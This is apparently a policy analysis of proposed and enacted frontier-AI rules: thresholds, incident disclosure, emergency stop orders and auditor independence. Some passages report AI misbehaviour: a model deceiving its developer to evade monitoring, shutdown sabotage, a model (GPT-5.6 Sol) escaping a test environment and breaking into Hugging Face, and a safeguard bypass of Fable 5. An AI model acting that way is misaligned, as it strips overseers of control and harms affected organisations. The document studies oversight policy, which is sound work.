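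Taking the highest score prevents a developer from offsetting one serious danger with three low scores, but it also covers a lot of ordinary software. Toh and Jain put any system offered for operational use in aviation or finance in at least Tier 3, so a modest model that helps an airline could face the same access rules as Mythos 5. Level 3 autonomy means working for long periods with authority to act on outside systems, and many commercial coding agents already do that.

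The scheme would probably also have kept Fable 5 from the general public, because its underlying capability is at the frontier and, in Toh and Jain's model, good safeguards mostly improve the terms of access *within* a tier. Anthropic instead relied on filters to offer the same weights to everyone. An official could treat the filtered product as a separate, less capable system, but the paper doesn't explain how to score such a system.

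Toh and Jain admit that their scheme relies on testing, which is still a young science, and would concentrate the best models in fewer hands. They also expect some weights to leak and some developers abroad to publish theirs anyway. As with the other capability rules, someone must test C's model before the scheme can be applied to it. The paper sets no numerical boundaries between the tiers.

### Can the thresholds keep up?

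Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given dangerous ability halves every *h* months, it falls to a tenth in about 3.3*h* months. For example, if *h* were eight months, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in a little over two years. The real rate varies by ability and is hard to measure, but any steady decline will eventually put dangerous models below a fixed threshold.

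Thresholds can also become too low. If developers train many models above 10^26 FLOP and none causes serious trouble, the rules may cover ordinary products while the frontier has moved to 10^27. A useful review clause therefore has to allow thresholds to be raised as well as lowered.

Anthropic would have a government agency review its criteria at least once a year, and it expects a capability threshold may make sense later. ARI would have the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a definition based on capability, with technical help from CAISI. ARI's scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Neither group has worked out the capability definition, which is the hardest part.

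The state reviews are weaker because they only produce recommendations. California's are due every year from January 2027, and New York's from January 2028, under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. California's review is also meant to keep the definitions focused on frontier models and well-resourced developers, so it is an unlikely route to C. An abandoned version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to send the legislature a plan if smaller developers became a substantial danger, but covering them would still have required a new law.

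Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce Department official would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least once every two years and could raise them by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to aim for thresholds that include the developers who present a catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of more efficient training methods. If such methods made models trained with 5×10^25 FLOP dangerous, the official could conclude that the compute threshold was too high but would have to leave it in place until Congress acted.

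This restriction addresses a reasonable worry that a regulator will keep expanding its reach over small companies. It also protects against the less likely of the two errors, if compute requirements keep falling. Congress could limit the power in other ways, such as letting the official lower the compute threshold only after published tests have shown a dangerous capability in models below it.

The EU's law is the only one already passed that offers a quick way to reach C. The European AI Office can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk, which puts it in the upper tier without new legislation. But this means a small developer can't be sure in advance whether it will face that tier's duties. The office also has to find out about the model, perhaps from an outside researcher or a competitor, as American officials did with the weakness in Fable 5.

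## What would developers have to disclose, to whom and when?

Of the three state laws and the EU's AI Act, only California's SB 53 and the AI Act apply in December 2026. Large developers in Illinois don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Applies from | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
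|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

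The figures for the Illinois fines come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and those for New York from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. New York rewrote much of its law in March 2026, but BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill lists the same fines. New York's financial regulator will write the detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

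The state fines are small for large developers. These companies have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. California's penalty clause also applies only to large developers. Developer B, the hypothetical company with a very big model and $50 million in revenue, would have to report incidents but would face no fine under that clause for failing to report them.

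### What goes into the documents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as dangerous, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it must follow its framework and can be fined if it doesn't. It can change the framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days.

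A developer must also publish a transparency report for every new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than the day it deploys the model. A smaller developer need only give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card is enough if it contains the required information.

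Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to any outside party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving Mythos Preview to the Glasswing partners would therefore require a transparency report, while sharing it with Britain's AISI for testing would not.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) is a little stricter. Developers need the state's agreement to use a different schedule, and their framework must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

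Illinois will add a yearly audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars auditor fees that depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, but does not have to test the model itself. A company could therefore pass with a framework that sets its danger thresholds far too high.

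The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. CSIS notes that the details are in a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code also commit to sending the European AI Office a safety report on each of these models by the time they release it.

### What counts as an incident?

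The three states use nearly the same list of *critical safety incidents*:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, steals them or alters them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

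Only the deception clause applies before anyone has been harmed. If a thief copied all of Mythos 5's weights, Anthropic would not have to report the theft as an incident in California until it had led to an injury or catastrophic damage. This gap is strange because the authorities would want to know about the theft while they could still act.

California requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

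The EU's code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Oddly, developers get twice as long to report a death as a breach. The breach category probably covers many thefts of model weights that the state laws miss.

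### What the new proposals would add

Anthropic would keep California's 15-day deadline for reporting, but developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if no one was injured. Its main addition is a public risk report at least every six months. For each of four risk categories, the developer would describe what its models can do, what safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. The report would cover every model the developer offers to customers and any substantially riskier model it uses internally.

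An outside evaluator would get the unredacted report and access to the developer's most capable models, and would publish a review. The evaluator would have to state whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions and whether the company had redacted too much. Developers would also publish a system card when releasing a materially more capable model "for general access". That phrase excludes restricted releases, so Anthropic's plan would not have required a system card for Project Glasswing in April, whereas SB 53 did require a transparency report.

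ARI is most concerned about AI that automates AI research, because the companies hold the evidence of it and rapid progress there could make every other safety rule out of date. It proposes that each developer file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it has automated its research. The timetable is modeled on American securities law, under which listed companies publish quarterly accounts and announce major events within days.

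The filings would rely on figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to work AI systems do on their own and the share of that work's output that a human examines. The developer would also report whether its staff can intervene before the results enter the company's wider research, and whether the work arrives slowly enough for anyone to review it properly. These measures are much more useful than a general assurance, because a company could truthfully report that humans supervise all its research while each of them approves thousands of changes a day.

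OpenAI wants CAISI to test the most capable models before their public release. Developers would publish the test results and their response, but would still decide whether to release the model. They would also share measurements of how much AI is speeding up their research. Incident reports would cover only "deployed models", which appears to exclude models still in training.

### Reporting a capability like a software flaw

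All these schemes require reports mainly on set dates, at a release or after an incident. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by O'Brien and colleagues (2024), would instead require a report when someone discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. The idea comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, often through a coordinating body, and withholds the details from the public until the maker has had time to fix it.

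The version for AI, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, works as follows:

1. A *finder* discovers the capability. This is usually the developer, but it could be a contractor, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a *coordinator*, preferably a government office set up by Congress. The office decides what kind of danger it is and who needs to know.
3. The coordinator passes the report to a working group of *defenders* for that danger. For cyberattacks this would be led by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.
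4. The defenders check the finding and prepare countermeasures. If the threat is severe enough, they take it to the National Security Council.

The coordinator would be small. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that it would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year, and would receive between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies.

The paper's worked example closely resembles what happened two years later. In the example, a company finds, partway through training, that a model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA confirms the result while the company tightens its security. Federal agencies then use the model to find and fix flaws across several industries. When a hostile country develops a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

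In 2026 Anthropic did much of this without a coordinator and chose the defenders itself. Defenders may get less time than the year in the example, because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier in cyber capability.

The comparison with software flaws is also imperfect. Publishing a flaw does little harm once everyone has installed a fix, but no such fix exists for a model's capability. Defenders can repair the particular flaws a model finds, yet the next model will find others, and in biology there may be nothing to repair.

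Developers have reasons not to report. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies feared leaks of their trade secrets and damage to their reputations. A tester could risk prosecution if a model worked out classified nuclear information. The paper therefore recommends legal protection for those who report and fixed deadlines for reporting. It cites a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

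When the paper came out, President Biden's executive order on AI required some companies to report certain test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 relies on voluntary participation.

### A dangerous finding with no incident

Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027, when all three state laws will apply, a large developer discovers that an unreleased model can take over a company's network without human help. Every regime below covers the developer. Its staff already use the model, nobody outside has access, and no harm has occurred. The developer plans a general release on 3 May. Suppose also that any three-monthly report is due on 31 March and any six-monthly report on 30 June.

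| Regime | Who must be told | By what day | Does the finding alone trigger a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | A state office, in confidence | 31 March, if the finding is part of an assessment of internal use | No |
| | The public | 3 May, in the transparency report | No |
| EU AI Act and code | The AI Office | 3 May, in the safety report | No |
| June executive order | Nobody | No deadline | No |
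| Anthropic's proposal | The public | 3 May, in the system card | No |
| ARI's proposal | A federal regulator | Whenever the developer's framework requires it | Probably |
| OpenAI's proposal | CAISI | Before 3 May, when it tests the model | No |
| Coordinated disclosure | The government coordinator | 4 February, if Congress adopted a 72-hour deadline | Yes |

Under the laws in the table, the finding alone does not require the developer to tell anyone. The state offices would probably hear first, after 58 days. This is uncertain because they receive summaries of the risk from internal use, and the developer might have assessed only what criminals could do with the model after release. The developer can also propose a slower schedule for sending the summaries.

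The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the conditions for the top tier, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission might therefore already know that the model exists. But the notice covers the model's general capabilities, not the new finding, and it is unclear how far the Act applies to a model that is never released outside the company.

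If the developer cancels the release, the state laws never require a public report on the model. But under Anthropic's plan, the 30 June risk report would have to cover the model if it was substantially riskier than the ones on sale.

Small changes to the facts would make the deadlines much earlier. If the model had also deceived its developer in everyday use to get around monitoring, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer would have to notify New York and Illinois by 4 February and California by 16 February. If the developer had instead found that the model had taken over much of the company's own research, ARI's four-day rule would require it to file by Friday 5 February.

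ARI's entry is "probably" because each developer would have to state in its framework when it will notify federal authorities, and a regulator would set minimum standards for those frameworks. A sensible standard would require developers to report this finding within days, but ARI proposes a specific deadline only for automated research.

An employee could report a danger sooner. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage these risks if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. So on 1 February, a member of the safety team could lawfully report such a danger even though the company had no duty to report it.

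This is close to what happened with Mythos Preview. SB 53 was already in force during the six weeks the model was used internally before its announcement, but the law set no deadline counted from the discovery.

### Public or confidential?

The state laws make the frameworks and model reports public but keep the incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential, so members of the public can't get them through a records request. The California Legislature reasoned that publishing these documents could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident.

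Public reports let outsiders compare what a company does with what it promised. Readers of the Mythos Preview system card, for example, could see that Anthropic's own framework had not required the company to hold the model back. If Anthropic had disclosed this only in a confidential filing to a state emergency office, only a few officials outside the company would have known.

But some information would be more useful to competitors than to the public. If a developer published how much of its computing power it used for automated research, and what that research was on, its rivals would learn where it was getting results. ARI would therefore require public summaries only for the part of each filing on safety, evaluation and oversight.

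A public report can also draw attention to a dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders can stay ahead only if attackers either don't know about a capability or can't get a model that has it. Anthropic gave up secrecy in April but kept control of access, which gave defenders some time. If a model is open-weight, attackers would learn from an announcement which file to download. Even if the model is hosted, competitors learn that the capability is achievable.

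When reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether officials read them or acted on them. From January 2027, California will publish an annual summary of anonymised and combined incidents. Only a handful of companies build these models, so the summary may have to be very vague to avoid identifying them.

An outside reviewer can reduce the conflict between disclosure and secrecy. Under all three state laws, a developer may redact trade secrets and security details from its public documents if it describes what it removed and why, but readers can't check whether the redactions are justified. The evaluator Anthropic proposes would see the full text and state publicly whether they were. Anthropic also sets a good test for the public version, which is that a reader should reach much the same conclusion about the overall risk as someone with all the company's information. The Illinois audit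 is weaker on this point because, in the Senate's version, the auditor sees everything but the state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

When a developer discovers a new capability, it is probably best to report it confidentially within days and publicly after defenders have had time to act, as is already done in computer security. The laws in force require only the public report, and only if the developer releases the model.

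### Does disclosure change anything without enforcement?

ARI's main complaint about the state laws is that they don't guarantee a good framework. A company could set a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it, publish it and follow it without breaking any rule. Anthropic also concedes that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI.

The record of voluntary promises supports the critics. Leading AI companies signed a set of safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. CSIS cites a tracker that later graded how well companies kept their commitments. Anthropic, one of the signatories, got a B–, and other leading developers got a C or worse. CSIS also cites a 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In that review, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

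Defenders of disclosure can answer that the state laws go further than the Seoul commitments. A large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A fine of $1 million will not change a decision worth billions, but a court finding that a company lied about safety could drive away customers and help people who sue it later.

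Legislators also need information before they can write stronger rules. O'Brien and colleagues quote Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, who said in 2024 that he couldn't legislate just because he was told to fear frontier models. He needed to know what the threat was. Heavy penalties can also discourage companies from looking hard for dangerous abilities. ARI proposes protecting developers from punishment based solely on a truthful disclosure.

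The best reply to the critics is that a report can reduce the danger even if nobody punishes the developer. Once officials know about a model's new ability, they can warn power companies, ask DNA suppliers to screen orders more carefully, check whether other models can do the same, and help software makers fix flaws. They need no power over the model to do this, but the report must arrive early and reach people who can use it. A quarterly summary to a state emergency office is a poor way to achieve either, so on this point the critics are right about the current laws, though not about disclosure in general.

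## Who could stop a release, and by what procedure?

Congress has never passed a law for stopping the release of a dangerous AI model, so the Commerce Department had to use export controls in June 2026. Most of that summer's drafts would give officials some power to stop a release, but they differ on who should hold it and whether a model that fails a test should stay off the market.

Besides the FRONTIER Act, the House has a second bill on this question, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

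| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What happens after a failed test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Only the developer | CAISI recommends fixes and the developer decides | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, perhaps only through a court | The agency may seek fines or a ban on further releases | Company proposal |
| ARI's blueprint | A senior official, then a court | The official may halt the model for 72 hours, or longer by going to court | Advocacy group's proposal |
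| Sexton's memo for Third Way | CAISI or licensed auditors | The model stays in | Think tank's proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary may suspend the model for up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | House bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary | Nothing, unless an incident has occurred outside testing | House bill |

### After a failed test

OpenAI would leave the release decision to the developer. CAISI would run mandatory tests but could only recommend fixes afterward. The law would set a deadline for the tests, and if CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The FDA worked under a similar deadline until 1962, but it could refuse a drug.

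The blueprint does put some pressure on developers. Besides requiring them to publish test results, it would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. But a model that did badly in its evaluation would apparently still qualify, because the rule only requires that it was evaluated.

Anthropic offers legislators a menu of stronger options. In one of them, a government agency could act in four cases:

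1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluation.
2. The outside evaluator lacked independence or qualifications.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator found that the models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards on.

The agency could then fine the developer, ban it from releasing more covered models until it corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Legislators could make the agency go to court for each remedy. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary measure that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

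The words "as deployed" in the fourth case seem to require a model that is already in use. If the model is still in the lab, the agency might have to wait for the release it wants to prevent, or argue that use by the company's own staff counts as deployment.

Sexton would keep a model that fails review off the market. His draft is the only one here that amounts to a licence in the strict sense. He writes that he doesn't want to give the government a standing veto, which he thinks it already has, but a review that every model must pass before release seems to amount to one. He sets no deadline for the review, so a slow reviewer could hold back a safe model indefinitely.

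### Emergency orders

ARI would mostly rely on developers to stop themselves. Each safety framework would have to state the conditions under which the developer halts its work, and work would also stop during any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate. For dangers that the standards did not foresee, a senior official, whose office the law would name, could use an emergency power to halt training, internal use or release, order specific fixes, or recall a model.

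ARI's proposed order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit that ARI doesn't specify. To win, the government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require every developer in its top tier to hire an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the government. If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk and that its developer had failed to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the IVO would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

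The Secretary could act against any developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP, even without an IVO's report. This power would cover Developer B, the invented company with a very large model and little revenue, but not Developer C, whose small model is good at breaking into networks.

An emergency order under the bill would have two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger left no time for that, the Secretary could skip the notice and explain why in writing. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by showing that the danger still existed.

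These orders could be much narrower than the June directive. The Secretary could restrict certain customers or uses, or ban a model only while a particular safeguard was missing. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean ten years in prison.

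The Kill Switch Act would allow an order only after a "covered incident", in which a model sabotages a shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, escapes control, or acts in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing do not count. The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year and offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, so it would not apply to a model that only the developer's staff use.

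The bill probably would not have helped in either of the cases its sponsors cite. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill addresses the problems behind the June directive. But the Commerce Department acted then because of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, which is not a covered incident under the bill. The other example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could argue that this happened during structured testing, and the government could reply that the test ended when the model got out.

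The two bills might also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such action only if it expressly mentioned that procedure, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't mention it.

A FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

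### One failed model under three procedures

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on Monday 8 March 2027. On 1 March, testers find that it can take over well-defended company networks and that a simple trick disables its safeguards. They judge the danger imminent. The developer disputes this and wants to go ahead.

Suppose also that the developer did not foresee the problem in its framework, that officials with the power to issue an order do so on Friday 5 March, and that the developer asks for a hearing the same day. Each procedure is fully in force, and everyone takes as long as the rules allow.

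| Date | OpenAI's blueprint | ARI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | CAISI reports the danger and recommends fixes | Government examiners report the danger | The IVO decides that the risk is imminent |
| 4 March | No further step | No further step | Last day for the IVO to tell the Secretary |
| 5 March | No further step | An official halts the release | The Secretary issues a provisional order |
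| 8 March | The model comes out | The halt ends unless the government has gone to court | The halt continues; last day to notify Congress |
| 4 April | The model is still available | The halt continues only if a court has extended it or is still considering the case within the time limit | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing; a final order may follow |
| 11 April | The model is still available | As on 4 April | The halt ends if there is no final order |
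| 3 July | The model is still available | As on 4 April | A final order issued on 4 April ends unless the Secretary renews it |

Under OpenAI's plan, the public would know about the danger but could still use the model. The developer might decide to wait because of the publicity, especially if large customers objected. Criminals would also learn which model to try.

ARI's plan gets the case to a judge fastest. The government would have 72 hours to prepare its petition, which is a short time to collect evidence about an unfamiliar ability. But filing the petition would keep the order in force for a time beyond the 72-hour limit.

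Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would wait up to 30 days for a decision from the Secretary, who also issued the order. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence at the hearing, but could choose the hearing officer. The developer could end the halt sooner by fixing the model. If it repaired the safeguards and applied on 10 March to have the halt lifted, it would get an answer by 24 March.

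Sexton's draft would block the model's release until it passed. Anthropic's might give the agency nothing to act on before 8 March, and the Kill Switch Act would not apply because the failure happened in a test.

### Would the auditors be independent?

The FRONTIER Act distinguishes between two kinds of audit, according to a favourable analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation. Large developers would need an outside auditor to check that they follow their own safety framework. Only very large developers would need an IVO to judge whether their safety practices are good enough.

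The bill oddly defines a model as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. A model with a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 billion in damage has an expected damage of $100 million, and a popular model could easily produce more value than that in a year. An IVO that applied the test this way could pass the model, and would then have no duty to refer it to the Secretary, however soon the damage might come. The Secretary could still stop the model with an emergency order, which does not depend on the benefits.

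The developer would choose and pay its IVO, so a lenient IVO might get more business. The bill would require IVOs to be independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. The government would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a proper fix. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, because one that keeps quiet to please a client could lose its whole business.

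But the bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO committed wilful misconduct and was not merely careless.

ARI accepts that some protection may help the first IVOs get started, but only while the government does the same examinations itself. Its plan has three phases:

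- In phase one, government examiners do all the work.
- In phase two, the government and one IVO chosen by the developer each examine every area of risk.
- In phase three, two IVOs examine each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

An area such as biological weapons could move to the next phase only after an official certified that enough qualified IVOs existed. The government would keep doing some examinations in every phase, and it alone would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate. A marked difference between two examinations of the same developer would trigger a review, which is a sensible way to catch a lenient auditor if the examiners don't copy each other's methods.

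ARI would also pass fees through a government-run fund, rotate the auditors and limit how much of an IVO's revenue could come from one developer. A strict revenue limit would be hard to set. An IVO that works only for five developers paying equal fees gets 20% of its revenue from each, so a 10% limit would force it to find other kinds of work. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market, which probably means a loose limit at first.

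Anthropic suggests that agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Random assignment reduces evaluators' incentive to be lenient more directly than disclosing their funding does, because developers can't choose who evaluates them.

### A self-regulatory body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body for AI like those in finance, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has developed the idea. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

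An AI version could ease staff shortages by hiring experts at industry salaries, and reduce delays by updating its tests faster than an agency can write regulations.

An industry self-regulatory body's power to stop a release would depend on whether the law required developers to be members. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't do business with the public, because the law requires membership. Without a similar law for AI, an expelled developer could keep releasing models.

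Industry influence would be a bigger problem for an AI body than it is in finance. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have fewer than ten major ones, which would supply most of its money and expertise. They could agree on standards that suit them all or that a new competitor could not afford. ARI rejects this approach for the auditors it proposes, who could not write or interpret the rules.

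### Political misuse

Under the FRONTIER Act, one politician, the Secretary, would have the power to stop a model. The Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security and would have to consult that official, but could ignore the advice.

The most serious weakness is the limit on court review of provisional orders. No court could review one before the Secretary issued a final order, except on a claim that the law was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the developer would never get an ordinary hearing in court. The June export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, which is shorter than a provisional order could last, so a similar restriction could begin and end without that hearing.

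The bill also requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before making the formal finding for a final order, but only if the department has published relevant methods. A Secretary whose department had published none would not have to prepare an assessment. Congress could fix this by requiring one in every case and allowing it to follow the order when time is short.

The bill also includes protections. Congress would receive every order within three days, and the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Because the bill's procedure would be exclusive, a developer could sue if officials used another law, or perhaps even informal pressure, to hold back a model for the same reason. Officials could try to get around this by citing a different reason, such as foreign access to the technology.

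ARI's early court review would be a stronger protection. Anthropic's option of limiting the agency to the four listed violations would be stronger still, because officials could not act on their own opinion of a model's risk. But if the developer and its evaluator both missed a danger, officials who spotted it could do nothing unless they also found a fault in the paperwork or the evaluation.

The Kill Switch Act gives a company quicker access to a court than the FRONTIER Act does. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, with no reply counting as a refusal. It could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. However, the bill sets no expiry date for an order, and it defines lost control broadly enough to include a model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. If an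 AI agent deleted a bank's files against instructions, that might count even if the bank quickly restored them. An official who disliked a company might therefore soon find grounds for an order against it.

Sexton acknowledges that giving CAISI the decision would invite White House interference, because CAISI is part of the executive branch. Private auditors might be better protected from politicians, but they would have more trouble getting classified information.

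### Delay and lack of staff

A slow procedure for stopping releases can hold up a safe model or stop a dangerous one too late. The FRONTIER Act is more exposed to the second problem because, as Sexton points out, nobody has to decide before a release whether the model should come out. An IVO would have to report at least every six months, and within seven days of learning that an earlier favourable report no longer held, but the developer could release a new model between regular reports.

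The government would have 180 days after the bill became law to write licensing rules for IVOs, and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. The first mandatory assessments might therefore start about 18 months after enactment. The Secretary could issue emergency orders before then, but would need another source of information about the models.

That source would probably be CAISI, whose budget is $15 million, according to Sexton. He wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. The pro-Trump think tank America First Policy Institute and the original draft of the Great American AI Act gave the same figure.

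A developer that just meets the FRONTIER Act's top spending threshold, $10 billion over three years, spends an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI, or $9 million a day. CAISI's current annual budget equals less than two days of that spending, and its proposed budget equals about eleven days. The policy analyst Neil Chilson counted six model releases in three months, which suggests about 24 a year. If CAISI spent its whole budget on testing them, it would have $625,000 per model now and about $4.2 million under the proposed budget.

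CAISI competes with the developers for staff, so more money would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI suggests faster hiring, higher pay and temporary government jobs for experienced AI researchers. These would help, but a tester who expects to return to a developer in a year has a reason not to offend it. ARI wants limits on such moves, which would protect the tests but make hiring harder.

If there were too few staff to test models, OpenAI's draft would allow untested models to be released, while Sexton's plan would block them and so delay the whole industry. ARI's plan would need the most government staff at the start, because federal examiners would do all the work in phase one.

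The FRONTIER Act moves much of the routine work to IVOs, but somebody still has to license them, read their reports and advise the Secretary in an emergency. A critique on the forum LessWrong is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's many duties but mentions no budget for them.

Another bill may help. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a measure by Representative Obernolte that would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

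### Stalled bills and a voluntary accord

LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had pushed for a committee vote that month. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face break-in, he also wanted to add rules on keeping models contained.

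The Kill Switch Act appears to be H.R. 9917, judging by the terms listed in PRIA's *HR9917*. Lieu said in an August interview that Congress needed to pass it this year (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

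On 29 September, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews of AI models mandatory. The same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the Commerce Department test its models, was not among the signatories.

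Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies in the accord had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, which makes it hard to know what expertise the auditors will need.

These commitments are voluntary, or "morally binding" as one news headline put it, so the government can't fine a company for breaking them. The deadlines cover teams, auditors and controls, not whether a model may be released. If an auditor found a serious danger in January and the company wanted to release the model anyway, officials would still have to rely on persuasion or export controls.

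## Would a licensing law survive in court?

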